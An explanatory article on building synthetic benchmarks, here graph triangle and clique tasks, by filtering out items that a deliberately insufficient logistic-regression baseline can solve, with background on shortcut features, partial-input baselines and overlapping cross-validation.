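# Filtering Synthetic Benchmarks with Deliberately Weak Classifiers to Remove Shortcuts

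## Synthetic benchmarks and the shortcuts they contain

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers that researchers use to compare models. In a synthetic benchmark, a computer program generates the items, such as random graphs, logic puzzles or arithmetic problems, and computes their answers. These programs often leave superficial clues to the right answer, which a model can use to score well without the ability being tested. One remedy is to train a deliberately weak classifier and build the benchmark mostly from the items it gets wrong. *Bermuda Triangles* (Tolmachev, Sakai and colleagues, 2021) presents this remedy for two puzzles about graphs and names it "undermanned logistic regression filtering".

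### Why researchers generate test items by program

When people write the answers to test questions, they make mistakes and disagree with one another. A program can compute the answers instead. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graph theory, games and other fields, and required that software could check the answer to every task without human judgement. Generators can also produce a practically unlimited supply of questions, so each test can use new ones. Once a fixed set of questions has been public for a while, a model may have seen them in training and may simply recall the answers.

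Control matters even more to researchers studying a single ability. They can change one of a generator's settings and leave the rest alone. In Reasoning Gym, these settings include the number of nodes in a graph, the degree of a polynomial and the length of a word. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in GT Bench, a set of 24 classical graph problems for language models. Its program writes the same graph in four formats: ordinary sentences, a more structured language, a list of each node's neighbours, and a table showing which nodes connect. Since the graph stays the same, a difference in score must come from the format. Hand-written questions seldom allow such a clean comparison. On a connectivity task with sparse graphs, accuracy ranged from 60.5% in the worst format to 89.1% in the best.

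Synthetic generators still need checks to ensure that their answers are correct. *ArgGYM* (2026) is a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Its generator first builds a candidate, which is an unfiltered item. It then checks that the candidate calls for the right kind of reasoning, computes the answer with an engine, and rejects candidates that fail. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited their own 50 generators and several rival collections, and found subtle mismatches among the generated problem, its display, the target answer and the scoring.

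Validity checks examine items one at a time, so they can miss shortcuts, which are properties of the whole collection. Every item can be sound and every answer correct while the answers still follow a pattern that lets a model find them without doing the intended work.

### Labels, features and classifiers

The right answer attached to an item is its label. A feature is any measurable property of the item that a model takes as input, such as the number of words in a sentence. A classifier is a model that takes features and returns a label, and logistic regression is one of the simplest. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and turns the sum z into a probability p:

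p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If p exceeds a threshold, often one half, the classifier outputs yes. Training finds weights that fit a set of examples with known labels. Each feature has a single weight, so the model cannot learn on its own that two features matter only in combination. This limitation makes it a poor choice for hard problems but useful when a weak classifier is needed.

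Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly, and it means little unless compared with what guessing would achieve. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model that predicts "no snow" every day for a city with 25 snowy days in a century is right 99.93% of the time but has no predictive power. In a benchmark with two equally common labels, chance is 50%. A benchmark's leakage is how much better than chance its shortcut features predict the label. Some researchers measure leakage with AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen "yes" item higher than a randomly chosen "no" item, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

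A fair measurement also needs items that the model was not trained on. *Cross-validation*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, explains that a model that had only memorized the labels of its training items would score perfectly on those items and fail on all others. Researchers therefore fit the model on a training set and measure it on a separate test set.

Researchers who want to use all their data for both training and testing use cross-validation. With 1,000 items and five folds, they split the items into five groups of 200, train a model on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat with a new model until each group has been the test group once. Every item is then tested exactly once, by a model that did not train on it.

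### How a generator leaves a shortcut

The target signal is the property of an item that the benchmark exists to test, such as whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. A shortcut feature is some other property that predicts the label in that dataset. The term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one underlying problem. A common example is an image classifier that relies on the background of a photograph and ignores the object in front. Many researchers use the word "spurious" instead, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes as largely synonymous, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model easily comes to rely on.

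A generator can leave a shortcut in a benchmark even when it contains no mistake. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses puzzles that list some facts and if-then rules, then ask whether a further statement follows. A program picks the number of facts and rules at random, fills them in at random, and computes the label by applying the rules, so every label is correct. Yet the answer is "true" for 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This happens because an additional rule can never invalidate a proof and may complete one, so puzzles with more rules have more provable statements. Someone who only counts the rules can therefore answer "true" to every 80-rule puzzle and be right more than 90% of the time.

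Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on puzzles from this generator. On new puzzles from the same generator, its accuracy was 95.5% even at a reasoning depth of six steps. Accuracy at that depth fell to 57.3% on puzzles from a second generator, which first sets which statements are true and then generates rules to match. Both generators cover the same space of puzzles and use the same laws of logic, so the drop shows that BERT had not learned a general method of deduction.

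BERT had learned to rely partly on the rule count. Its accuracy at six steps was 88.3%, about seven points lower, on a version of the original puzzles in which "true" and "false" were about equally common at each rule count up to 80. BERT is much smaller than the models of 2026, so its failure is weak evidence about them. However, any model trained on the original puzzles could learn the same link between rule count and answer.

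Text benchmarks also contain shortcuts, even when people wrote them by hand. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a logistic regression on six surface features of answers, including length and the number of negations, without showing it the questions. Their main case was TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods. They used a version with 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where chance is 50%. The shortcuts are much stronger in HaluEval QA, a benchmark with machine-written false answers. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, and the six features reach an AUC of 0.973.

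Whether a feature like this is a shortcut can be a matter of judgement. Many TruthfulQA questions concern popular misconceptions, so it is often reasonable for a true answer to contain a denial, and Namjoo and colleagues themselves advise caution about the role of negation. Graphs are attractive partly because graph tasks can be defined mathematically, which leaves less room for dispute.

### The graph tasks in *Bermuda Triangles*

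A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. The nodes might be people and the edges friendships, or the nodes might be atoms and the edges chemical bonds. The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet at it. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge between them, and a triangle is a clique of three nodes. A shortest path between two nodes is a route that uses as few edges as possible, and the distance between the nodes is the number of edges on that path.

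A graph with four nodes and four edges may be a square, which contains no triangle, or a triangle with the fourth node attached to one corner. The node and edge counts therefore do not determine whether a graph contains a triangle. They may still predict it fairly well across a large collection if the generator tends to put more edges in graphs that have triangles. In a benchmark for triangle detection, the presence of a triangle is the target signal and the number of edges is a possible shortcut feature.

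Tolmachev and three colleagues at Fujitsu, in work presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference, tested whether graph neural networks learn the shape of a graph, as many in the field assumed. Such a network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it, layer by layer, from the lists of the neighbouring nodes. The group devised two tasks that look easy and depend only on shape. In the first, the model has to tell whether a graph contains exactly one triangle or none. None of the standard graph neural networks they tried fully solved this task. In the second, a graph contains two cliques of four nodes each, and the model has to tell whether they are near each other or far apart, with the dividing line at a distance of four. The researchers worried that a model might succeed by something like counting edges, in which case its score would not measure whether it had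 learned shape. They described spurious correlations as a second, unwanted task hidden in the data, and they thought a graph neural network excessive for any problem that a simple classifier could solve from overall counts. A logistic regression using a few such counts correctly labelled 87% of the unfiltered triangle candidates and 82.5% of the clique candidates, where chance was 50%.

### The method in four steps

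Their remedy leaves the generator as it is and works on its output.

1. Generate many more candidates than the benchmark needs.
2. Train an insufficient baseline on them, meaning a classifier whose features cannot determine the label, and record which candidates it gets wrong. (Tolmachev and colleagues call such a classifier "undermanned".)
3. Keep mostly the candidates that the baseline got wrong at least once.
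4. Train and test the real models on what remains.

The second step can detect shortcuts because the baseline is given only some counts and has no access to the triangle itself. If it beats chance on candidates outside its training data, the counts must carry information about the label, and that information comes from the way the generator makes graphs. A shortcut may be enough to label the candidates that the baseline gets right. This detection is rough, since random guessing would also get half the candidates right, and the filter discards some graphs that would have made good test items.

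Tolmachev and colleagues could accept that waste because a generator can replace discarded graphs with some more computing time. They started from 200,000 candidates, half with each label, and ended with 10,000 graphs for training and 1,000 for testing. Few people who write questions by hand could accept losing more than nine in ten of them. The public release, Fujitsu Laboratories' *bermudatriangles*, has a further 1,000 validation graphs per task, which researchers use to tune a model before the final test.

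## What makes a baseline deliberately insufficient

The method depends on a classifier whose features leave out information the task requires, so that it cannot do the task however much data and computing power go into training it. Low accuracy alone does not make a baseline insufficient, because a small or badly tuned classifier may still improve.

### The definition, and a proof for the 2021 features

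A set of features is insufficient for a task if two items can have the same value for every feature but different labels. If items a and b are such a pair, with feature values φ(a) = φ(b), then f(φ(a)) = f(φ(b)) for any classifier f. The classifier gives both items the same label, which must be wrong for at least one of them. This holds whether f is logistic regression or a neural network of any size.

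Tolmachev and colleagues built their features from four templates, each a pattern that can yield many features:

- the degree of a node
- the degrees of the two nodes that an edge joins
- the number of nodes in the graph
- the number of edges in the graph

The first two templates each produce two kinds of features, one for presence and one for count. For example, one feature records whether any node has degree five, and another records how many nodes do. The edge template works the same way for edges that join nodes of two given degrees, such as two and five.

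Two small graphs prove that these features are insufficient for triangle detection. One is a cycle of seven nodes, and the other is a triangle plus a separate cycle of four nodes.

| | Cycle of seven | Triangle and cycle of four |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 7 |
| Edges | 7 | 7 |
| Nodes of degree two | 7 | 7 |
| Edges joining two nodes of degree two | 7 | 7 |
| Triangles | 0 | 1 |

No other degree occurs in either graph, so all the features have the same values for both, yet only the second graph contains a triangle. Both graphs also obey the 2021 dataset's rule that a graph has exactly one triangle or none. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) shows a similar limit of neural networks with a more common example, a hexagon and two separate triangles, but that pair would break the rule.

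The proof also works when both graphs are connected. The corners and edges of a cube form a connected graph with eight nodes of degree three, 12 edges and no triangles. We can build a second graph by joining each of three nodes to each of three others, then replacing one node with a triangle whose corners each take over one of that node's three edges. This graph is also connected and has eight nodes of degree three and 12 edges, but it contains one triangle.

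The features are insufficient for the clique task too. Suppose two nodes on a 12-node ring are each joined with three new nodes to form a clique of four. Every count of degrees and edges is the same whether the two ring nodes are two steps apart, which puts the cliques near each other, or six steps apart, which puts them far apart.

In *Systematic Topology Analysis and Generation Using Degree Correlations*, Mahadevan, Krioukov and colleagues (2006) devised a scale for maps of the Internet. The same scale shows how far the features fall short. Level 0 gives a graph's average degree, and level 1 gives the number of nodes with each degree. Level 2 gives the number of edges between nodes of each pair of degrees. Level 3 describes sets of three connected nodes, counting triangles separately from open chains. Each level determines all the levels below it. The 2021 templates reach level 2, one level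 short of the target signal.

### Insufficient in principle, weak in practice

A single pair of graphs is enough for the proof, but it does not reveal how often such pairs occur in the data. Call all items with the same feature values a cell. A feature set is insufficient if at least one possible cell contains both labels. How well a classifier can do with those features depends on how evenly the labels mix across all the cells:

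highest possible accuracy = sum over cells of (share of items in the cell) × (share of the commoner label in that cell)

Suppose that 99.8% of a generator's output falls in cells with only one label, and the rest falls in cells with an even mix. The features are insufficient, but a classifier using them could still reach 99.9% accuracy. If every cell had an even mix, the same classifier could reach only 50%. The same proof of insufficiency applies in both cases, even though the features reveal almost every label in the first case and none in the second.

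The Weisfeiler–Leman test is a well-known case of this gap in graph theory. It compares two graphs by giving every node the same colour and then repeatedly recolouring each node according to the colours of its neighbours. If the two graphs end up with different collections of colours, they are different graphs. The test cannot separate the seven-node pair, because every node in both graphs always has two neighbours of its own colour. Yet *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the test separates graphs drawn uniformly at random with probability approaching one as the graphs grow. When all nodes start with identical features, standard graph neural networks can only separate graphs that this test separates, so they fail on the seven-node pair, as the baseline does.

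Degree counts can also be very informative about real networks. Mahadevan and colleagues found that random graphs matching an Internet map up to level 2 were close enough to the original for most practical purposes. This is consistent with the 2021 baseline scoring well above chance on both tasks. Tolmachev and colleagues wrote that such a classifier should ideally have low accuracy even before filtering, but that this may not be possible with randomly generated data.

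### Withholding information, capacity or training

A researcher can weaken a baseline by withholding information from it, restricting the functions it can compute, or restricting its training. Only withholding information makes the baseline insufficient in the sense defined above.

Encryption shows the difference between information and the capacity to use it. An encrypted message contains everything that the plain text contains, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a measure. They fix a family V of allowed models and define the usable information in an input X about a label Y as

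I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error that a model in V can reach with X, where the error on an item is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average error without X. If V includes every possible model, the difference between the two equals Shannon's mutual information, which does not depend on anyone's computing ability. A designer can weaken a baseline by withholding features, which shrinks X, or by choosing a linear classifier, which shrinks V.

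A logistic regression that receives a one or a zero for each possible edge in a graph, marking it as present or absent, cannot detect triangles, even though this input determines whether the graph has one. In a graph with nodes numbered 1 to 4, the triangles 1-2-3 and 1-2-4 together use exactly the same edges as the stars centred on nodes 1 and 2. A linear score adds up edge weights, so the two triangles have the same total score as the two stars. No threshold can therefore have both triangles above it and both stars, which contain no triangle, below it. This baseline is weak but not insufficient, and a neural network with the same input could learn the task.

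The 2021 baseline is weak in both ways, and its feature list shows how they interact. The counts from the edge template determine nearly all the other features. For instance, the number of degree-three nodes is the number of edge ends at such nodes divided by three. The presence features add no information either, since a count shows whether it is zero, but they do add capacity, because a weighted sum cannot turn a count into a yes or no.

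Because the features make the baseline insufficient, a researcher could replace the logistic regression with a stronger classifier and still be sure that it cannot solve the task. The stronger classifier might find shortcuts in combinations of counts that a weighted sum misses. Results from natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, suggest that the choice of classifier matters. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, trained two classifiers on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, whose hypotheses people wrote, a simple word-based model (Naive Bayes) reached 64% and BERT reached 72%. On hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote, they reached 92% and 96%. BERT also has access to word order, so capacity alone does not explain the gap, but testing only Naive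 Bayes would have underestimated the leakage.

An advantage of restricting capacity alone is that nobody has to know in advance where the shortcuts are. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) gave both sentences of each pair in MNLI, a large inference dataset, to a language model with 4 million parameters. It reached 67%, compared with 84% for their main model, which had 110 million parameters. They then sorted 1,000 training examples that the small model had got wrong with high certainty. In 46% it had answered "contradiction", and almost all of those hypotheses contained a negation. In 51% it had answered "entailment", and most of those pairs shared many words. Other researchers had already found both shortcuts by hand.

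However, a small model will not necessarily rely only on shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues trained their main model to make up for the errors of a weak model, and tried weak models of several sizes. With a larger weak model of 41.4 million parameters, the main model's accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%, because the weak model got so many ordinary examples right that the main model learned little from them. A filter that relies on limited capacity alone may likewise discard items that a small model has solved without shortcuts.

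Restricting training carries the same risk. Sanh and colleagues contrast their method with one by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), who kept a full-size model but trained it on only 2,000 examples. Both methods assume that the model will learn the shortcut before the task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the shortcut is not always simpler than the task, so practitioners need to know how complex each is. Withholding information avoids this assumption, but the researcher has to guess which features might contain a shortcut.

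### Choosing features that are just not enough

Tolmachev and colleagues describe their feature set as "just-not-enough", and a feature set can fail to meet that description by being too weak or too strong. Suppose the generator tends to put more edges in graphs with triangles, but the baseline receives only the number of nodes. If graphs with and without triangles have the same range of sizes, the baseline performs at chance. Its errors are then unrelated to the number of edges, so the filter does not remove the shortcut.

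Too rich a feature set does more damage. A researcher might add the average clustering coefficient, a routine network statistic that measures how often two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other. Any two such neighbours form a triangle with the node, so the coefficient is above zero exactly when the graph contains a triangle. Adding it therefore gives the baseline the target signal. A single triangle raises the average a lot in a small graph but barely changes it in a large one, so the classifier will easily get the small graph right. The filter would then tend to remove small graphs with an obvious triangle, which are legitimately easy, and the benchmark would drift towards large graphs for no good reason.

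Insufficient features can legitimately determine the label for some graphs. A graph with fewer than three edges cannot contain a triangle, and Mantel's theorem of 1907 guarantees a triangle in any graph with n nodes and more than n²/4 edges. A model that used these facts would be reasoning about triangles, not exploiting patterns left by the generator. The 2021 rule of at most one triangle happens to exclude all such dense graphs except the triangle itself, since any with more than three nodes contains at least two triangles. Designers of a benchmark without that rule would have to decide whether to keep these dense graphs.

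### Baselines with only part of the input

Researchers in language processing were using insufficient baselines before 2021. The best-known example is the hypothesis-only classifier, which never receives the premise. It fits the definition above because the same hypothesis can have different labels with different premises. For example, "There are animals outdoors" follows from "Two dogs are running through a field" but not from "Two dogs are asleep in a kitchen".

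In 2018, two groups showed that such classifiers did far better than they should. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a text classifier on only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, where always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MNLI, it reached 53.9% against 35.4%. The clues came from how the datasets were made. Paid workers were given a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same tricks, such as adding "nobody" or "never" to produce a contradiction, or replacing "dog" with "animal" to produce an entailment.

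*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural network given only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, it beat always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, which a program had converted from an older resource, it reached 86.6% accuracy, above the best published result of 80.6% for models using both sentences. On some of the others, it did no better than guessing the most common label.

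Both groups recognized that a high score without the premise is sometimes legitimate. Poliak and colleagues distinguished knowledge about the world, which may be a fair part of understanding language, from statistical accidents of a dataset. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that "animal" really is more general than "dog", and that deleting every easy item could keep a model from learning such relations.

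Datasets written by language models can also contain shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak gave language models the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, and GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Researchers still use hypothesis-only classifiers, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one from a pre-trained language model.

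These classifiers are generally called partial-input baselines. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, stress that a baseline's success proves only that the data contain a shortcut, not that a model given the full input uses it. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of another item and found that models' reliance on such shortcuts varied by task and dataset.

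### Audits of agent-failure benchmarks in 2026

Insufficient baselines have recently exposed shortcuts in benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent's run to fail. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, argue that a good answer should come from comparing steps. In one run, an agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step records that the book is not there. The same declaration would be correct in a run where the agent had found the book, so the text of one step is insufficient in principle.

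Xu and Gao's main case is Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose makers insert an error at one step and then let the run continue. They trained a logistic regression on the word frequencies of individual steps. It scores each step without access to the task or the other steps, and the highest-scoring step becomes its answer. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all runs of the same task in the same fold, so the classifier was never tested on a task it had trained on. The table gives the share of runs in which it found the faulty step, for the two agent systems in the benchmark that record their reasoning.

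| Text available from each step | ALFAgent (311 runs) | smolagents (3,276 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole step | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| Just the agent's reasoning | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Everything but the reasoning | 21.2% | 72.1% |

Given the whole run, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs. The classifier still scored 98.4% after phrases that recurred across faulty steps were deleted, so no single giveaway phrase explains its success. ALFAgent runs also contain no reasoning text after the inserted error, so a cruder rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of the 311 runs.

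Xu and Gao also tested whether models use this second shortcut. They trained two small language models on the ALFAgent labels, and both learned to depend on where the reasoning stops. The trained models scored at least 99.7%, but they lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on these labels, lost at most nine points.

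A second benchmark, AFTraj, contains both inserted errors and failures that agents produced on their own, so results on the two can be compared to see the effect of insertion. A word-frequency classifier given only the current step tied with GPT-4.1 overall, and each got 82 of 163 failures right. The classifier scored higher than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but lower on natural failures (20.0% to 54.5%). This suggests that inserting errors leaves traces in the text, although the inserted and natural failures also come from different kinds of task.

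The ALFAgent result may not be entirely due to leakage. Xu and Gao acknowledge that some faulty steps may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone. Such an item would be legitimately easy, and their tests cannot distinguish it from one that contains traces of the insertion. This doubt applies less to the graph features, because degree counts do not describe triangles.

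Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, gave their baselines even less information. Each rule uses only the position of a step, and always names the first, the middle or the last one. They propose scoring any method by its accuracy minus that of the best such rule, and did so on 14 parts of five benchmarks. On three parts in which agents mostly gave up early, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every method they tested.

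This result comes from how the failures were labeled. In one set of 596 failures, replaying the runs confirmed that a particular step had made success impossible in only 66. In the others, the agent had stopped trying, and by convention the label marked where it stopped, usually at or near the end of the run. On the failures with a confirmed step, the best position rule fell to near chance.

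## Scoring items by overlapping cross-validation

An insufficient baseline's overall accuracy shows whether a collection contains shortcuts, but filtering also requires knowing which candidate items can be solved using those shortcuts. Overlapping cross-validation tests each candidate the same number of times, always with classifiers that did not train on it. A candidate's error count is the number of these tests in which the baseline got it wrong.

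### The procedure

The procedure Tolmachev and colleagues describe has two settings: n, the number of folds, and m, the number of folds each classifier trains on, which must be smaller than n.

1. Shuffle the candidates and split them into n folds of equal size.
2. Train a new insufficient baseline on folds 1 to m.
3. Use it to label every candidate in the other n − m folds, and add one to the error count of each candidate it gets wrong.
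4. Shift the training folds by one, so that the second round trains on folds 2 to m + 1, and repeat with a new classifier. After fold n, continue with fold 1.
5. Stop after n rounds.

With n = 5 and m = 3, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Training folds | Test folds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 1 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 5, 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

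Every fold appears twice in the last column, so each candidate gets two labels and its error count is 0, 1 or 2. A candidate in fold 1, for instance, gets its labels in rounds 2 and 3. If there are 200,000 candidates, each fold has 40,000, and each classifier trains on 120,000 and labels the other 80,000. The five rounds produce 400,000 labels. In general, each candidate gets n − m labels.

In ordinary cross-validation, m = n − 1, so each candidate gets one prediction and its error count is either 0 or 1. Tolmachev and colleagues count correct predictions instead, but subtracting their count from n − m gives the error count.

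Their description does not mention the shuffle in step 1, which matters if a generator writes all the graphs of one label first. Suppose the first 100,000 candidates contain a triangle and the rest do not. Without a shuffle, round 1 would train on 100,000 graphs with triangles and 20,000 without, then test only on graphs without triangles. The classifier would make many errors just because of the file order.

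### Why a classifier must not score its own training items

Suppose that only one candidate graph has an edge joining a node of degree 9 to a node of degree 14. The edge template's features for this pair of degrees are then zero for every other candidate. A classifier trained on this graph can weight those features to get the graph's label right without changing the result for any other graph. The graph would then have no errors and look easy, even though no pattern in the generator reveals its answer. When the graph is in a test fold, the classifier has no examples from which to learn those weights and has to rely on features that other graphs share.

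Large models can memorize much of their training data. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compared several ways to rate how difficult an example is. One was the loss (a measure of error) of a ResNet-18 neural network on its training images. After 180 passes through the data, this loss no longer correlated with the other ratings, and the paper suggests that the network had memorized the images. Another rating, the c-score, avoids this problem by using only models that were not trained on the example being rated.

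A logistic regression on degree counts has much less capacity to memorize 120,000 graphs, so the distortion would probably be small in the 2021 filter. Each round still needs a new classifier, because if the round 1 classifier continued training in round 2, it would keep what it had learned from fold 1, which is now a test fold.

### What more predictions per item add

The 2021 baseline got 13% of the triangle candidates wrong. If each candidate gets k predictions and the errors are independent, the share of candidates with at least one error is

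1 − 0.87^k

The table gives this share for several values of k, and the same calculation for the clique task, where the error rate was 17.5%. The last column uses an invented example in which most errors recur. In this example, the baseline always gets 10% of the triangle candidates wrong, gets another 6% wrong half the time, and always gets the rest right, so its error rate is also 13%.

| Predictions per candidate (k) | Triangles, independent errors | Cliques, independent errors | Triangles, mostly recurring errors |
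|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 17.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 24% | 32% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 34% | 44% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% | 15.8% |

Errors in the real filter are not independent, partly because the classifiers that score the same candidate share much of their training data. In the five-fold example, the classifiers in rounds 2 and 3 share folds 3 and 4, two-thirds of their training data. Some candidates would also mislead classifiers that share no training data. If graphs with triangles tend to have more edges, a graph with a triangle and very few edges will mislead any classifier that has learned this tendency.

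For the triangle task, the true share therefore lies between 13%, where every error recurs, and the figure for independent errors. It is probably near 13%, because logistic regressions that use the same features and each train on about 100,000 graphs should learn similar weights and misclassify mostly the same graphs.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) trained ten logistic regressions on random resamples of the same training data from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. All ten gave the same prediction for one person in the test set but split five to five on another. The paper searched for these two extreme cases, so they do not show how common such agreement or disagreement is. It also found that agreement among models is independent of whether they are right. An item on which all the models agree can therefore have an error count of zero or the highest possible count.

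Making more predictions per candidate gives better information about borderline candidates. If a newly trained baseline would get a candidate wrong half the time, that candidate has a 50% chance of showing no error after one prediction, 25% after two independent predictions and 3% after five. The extra predictions were not needed to find enough graphs, since a single prediction for each of the 200,000 triangle candidates would yield about 26,000 errors, more than twice the 12,000 graphs that Fujitsu released for the task.

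A graded count also separates this borderline candidate from one that the baseline gets wrong every time, though both may have at least one error. Shortcut features barely predict the borderline candidate's label, but they strongly predict the wrong label for the other candidate. This difference matters when a designer decides how many of each kind to keep.

With only two or three predictions, the count is still a rough measure. If a candidate's true error rate is p and the predictions are independent, the standard deviation of its observed error rate is

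√(p(1 − p) / k)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.35 with two predictions, 0.22 with five and 0.11 with 20. Overlap between training sets makes the real uncertainty larger. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) notes that researchers often average difficulty scores over many runs to make them more consistent. It measures how much the scores of individual images vary between runs, so that practitioners can judge how many runs they need.

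Overlap also affects the estimate of the baseline's overall accuracy. The 400,000 labels in the five-fold example contain less information than 400,000 independent ones would. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) warns that ignoring the correlation between test errors can make an estimate of uncertainty far too low. A very narrow error bar on an overlapping filter's accuracy is therefore suspect.

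### The cost of a smaller training set

When n is fixed, each extra prediction per candidate takes one fold away from training. Each classifier trains on a fraction m/n = 1 − k/n of the candidates. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, the expected error in cross-validation depends only on the size of the training set, and it usually rises as the training set shrinks.

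This is a problem for a filter because an error count does not show why the classifier was wrong. It may have got a graph wrong because the shortcuts do not predict its answer, or because it had too little data to learn them. In the second case, the filter keeps a graph that a better-trained baseline would have solved by shortcuts.

A larger n avoids most of this cost, at the price of training more classifiers. The table shows the effect for 200,000 candidates.

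| n | m | Predictions per candidate | Training graphs per classifier | Classifiers to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 160,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 120,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 80,000 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 160,000 | 10 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 160,000 | 25 |

Logistic regression takes so little compute to train that even 25 classifiers would be practical. A small m also does little harm when a generator supplies so many candidates. The 80,000 training graphs in the third row are eight times the 10,000 in the finished benchmark's training set. If a shortcut is too faint for the baseline to learn from 80,000 graphs, a similar model is unlikely to learn it from 10,000.

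Losing 40% of the training data matters more when a dataset has only a few thousand hand-written items, because it can noticeably weaken the classifier. A designer then has more reason to keep m close to n. The survey describes experiments on synthetic and biological data in which ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90% of the items, already had close to the lowest bias of the methods compared.

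### Repeated random splits

Some filters draw a new random split in every round instead of shifting folds. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) did this for questions about the order of events. It trained a logistic regression on each of 20 random subsets of the training data and used each model to label the remaining items. The inputs were vectors that a large language model had computed from the text. Each item's score was the fraction of its predictions that were correct, and the filter removed items that scored above 0.8. AFLite, a filter used by Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), computes the same score.

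The division is necessary because random splits do not test every candidate equally often. Suppose the five rounds in the earlier example used independent random splits, each with 60% of the candidates for training and 40% for testing. Candidates would still get two predictions on average, but only 35% would get exactly two. About 8% would get none, which is more than 15,000 of the 200,000 candidates. Another 1% would get five.

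A rule based on whether a candidate has at least one error would treat these candidates unequally. If errors were independent, a triangle candidate with one prediction would have a 13% chance of an error, and one with five would have a 50% chance. A ratio corrects for the different totals, but it is much less reliable when based on one prediction than on five. More rounds make it rare for a candidate to have no prediction, and after 20 such splits, only about seven of the 200,000 would have none.

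Random splits have some advantages. A designer can add rounds without changing the share of data used for training, and the training sets overlap a little less. In the five-fold example, two classifiers that score the same candidate share 67% of their training data, whereas two random samples of 60% of the data share 60% of their items on average.

Fixed folds also keep the same candidates together throughout. In the example, two candidates share a test set twice if they are in the same fold, once if they are in neighbouring folds, and never otherwise. The 2009 survey describes an alternative, balanced incomplete cross-validation, which tests each item the same number of times and puts each pair of items in the test set together equally often.

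Repeating ordinary cross-validation after a new shuffle is a simpler way to give every candidate the same number of predictions while varying the training sets more. Two repeats of five-fold cross-validation train ten classifiers on 160,000 graphs each and give each candidate exactly two predictions. Overlapping cross-validation with n = 10 and m = 8 takes the same compute and gives the same number of predictions.

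Results from other fields tend to favour balanced folds, but they apply only indirectly. *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation* (2012) studied how to estimate the shape of a distribution. With at least three folds and enough data, balanced folds had 1.5 to 3 times less variance than the same number of independent random splits. This result concerns estimates averaged over all the items, whereas a filter needs scores for individual items.

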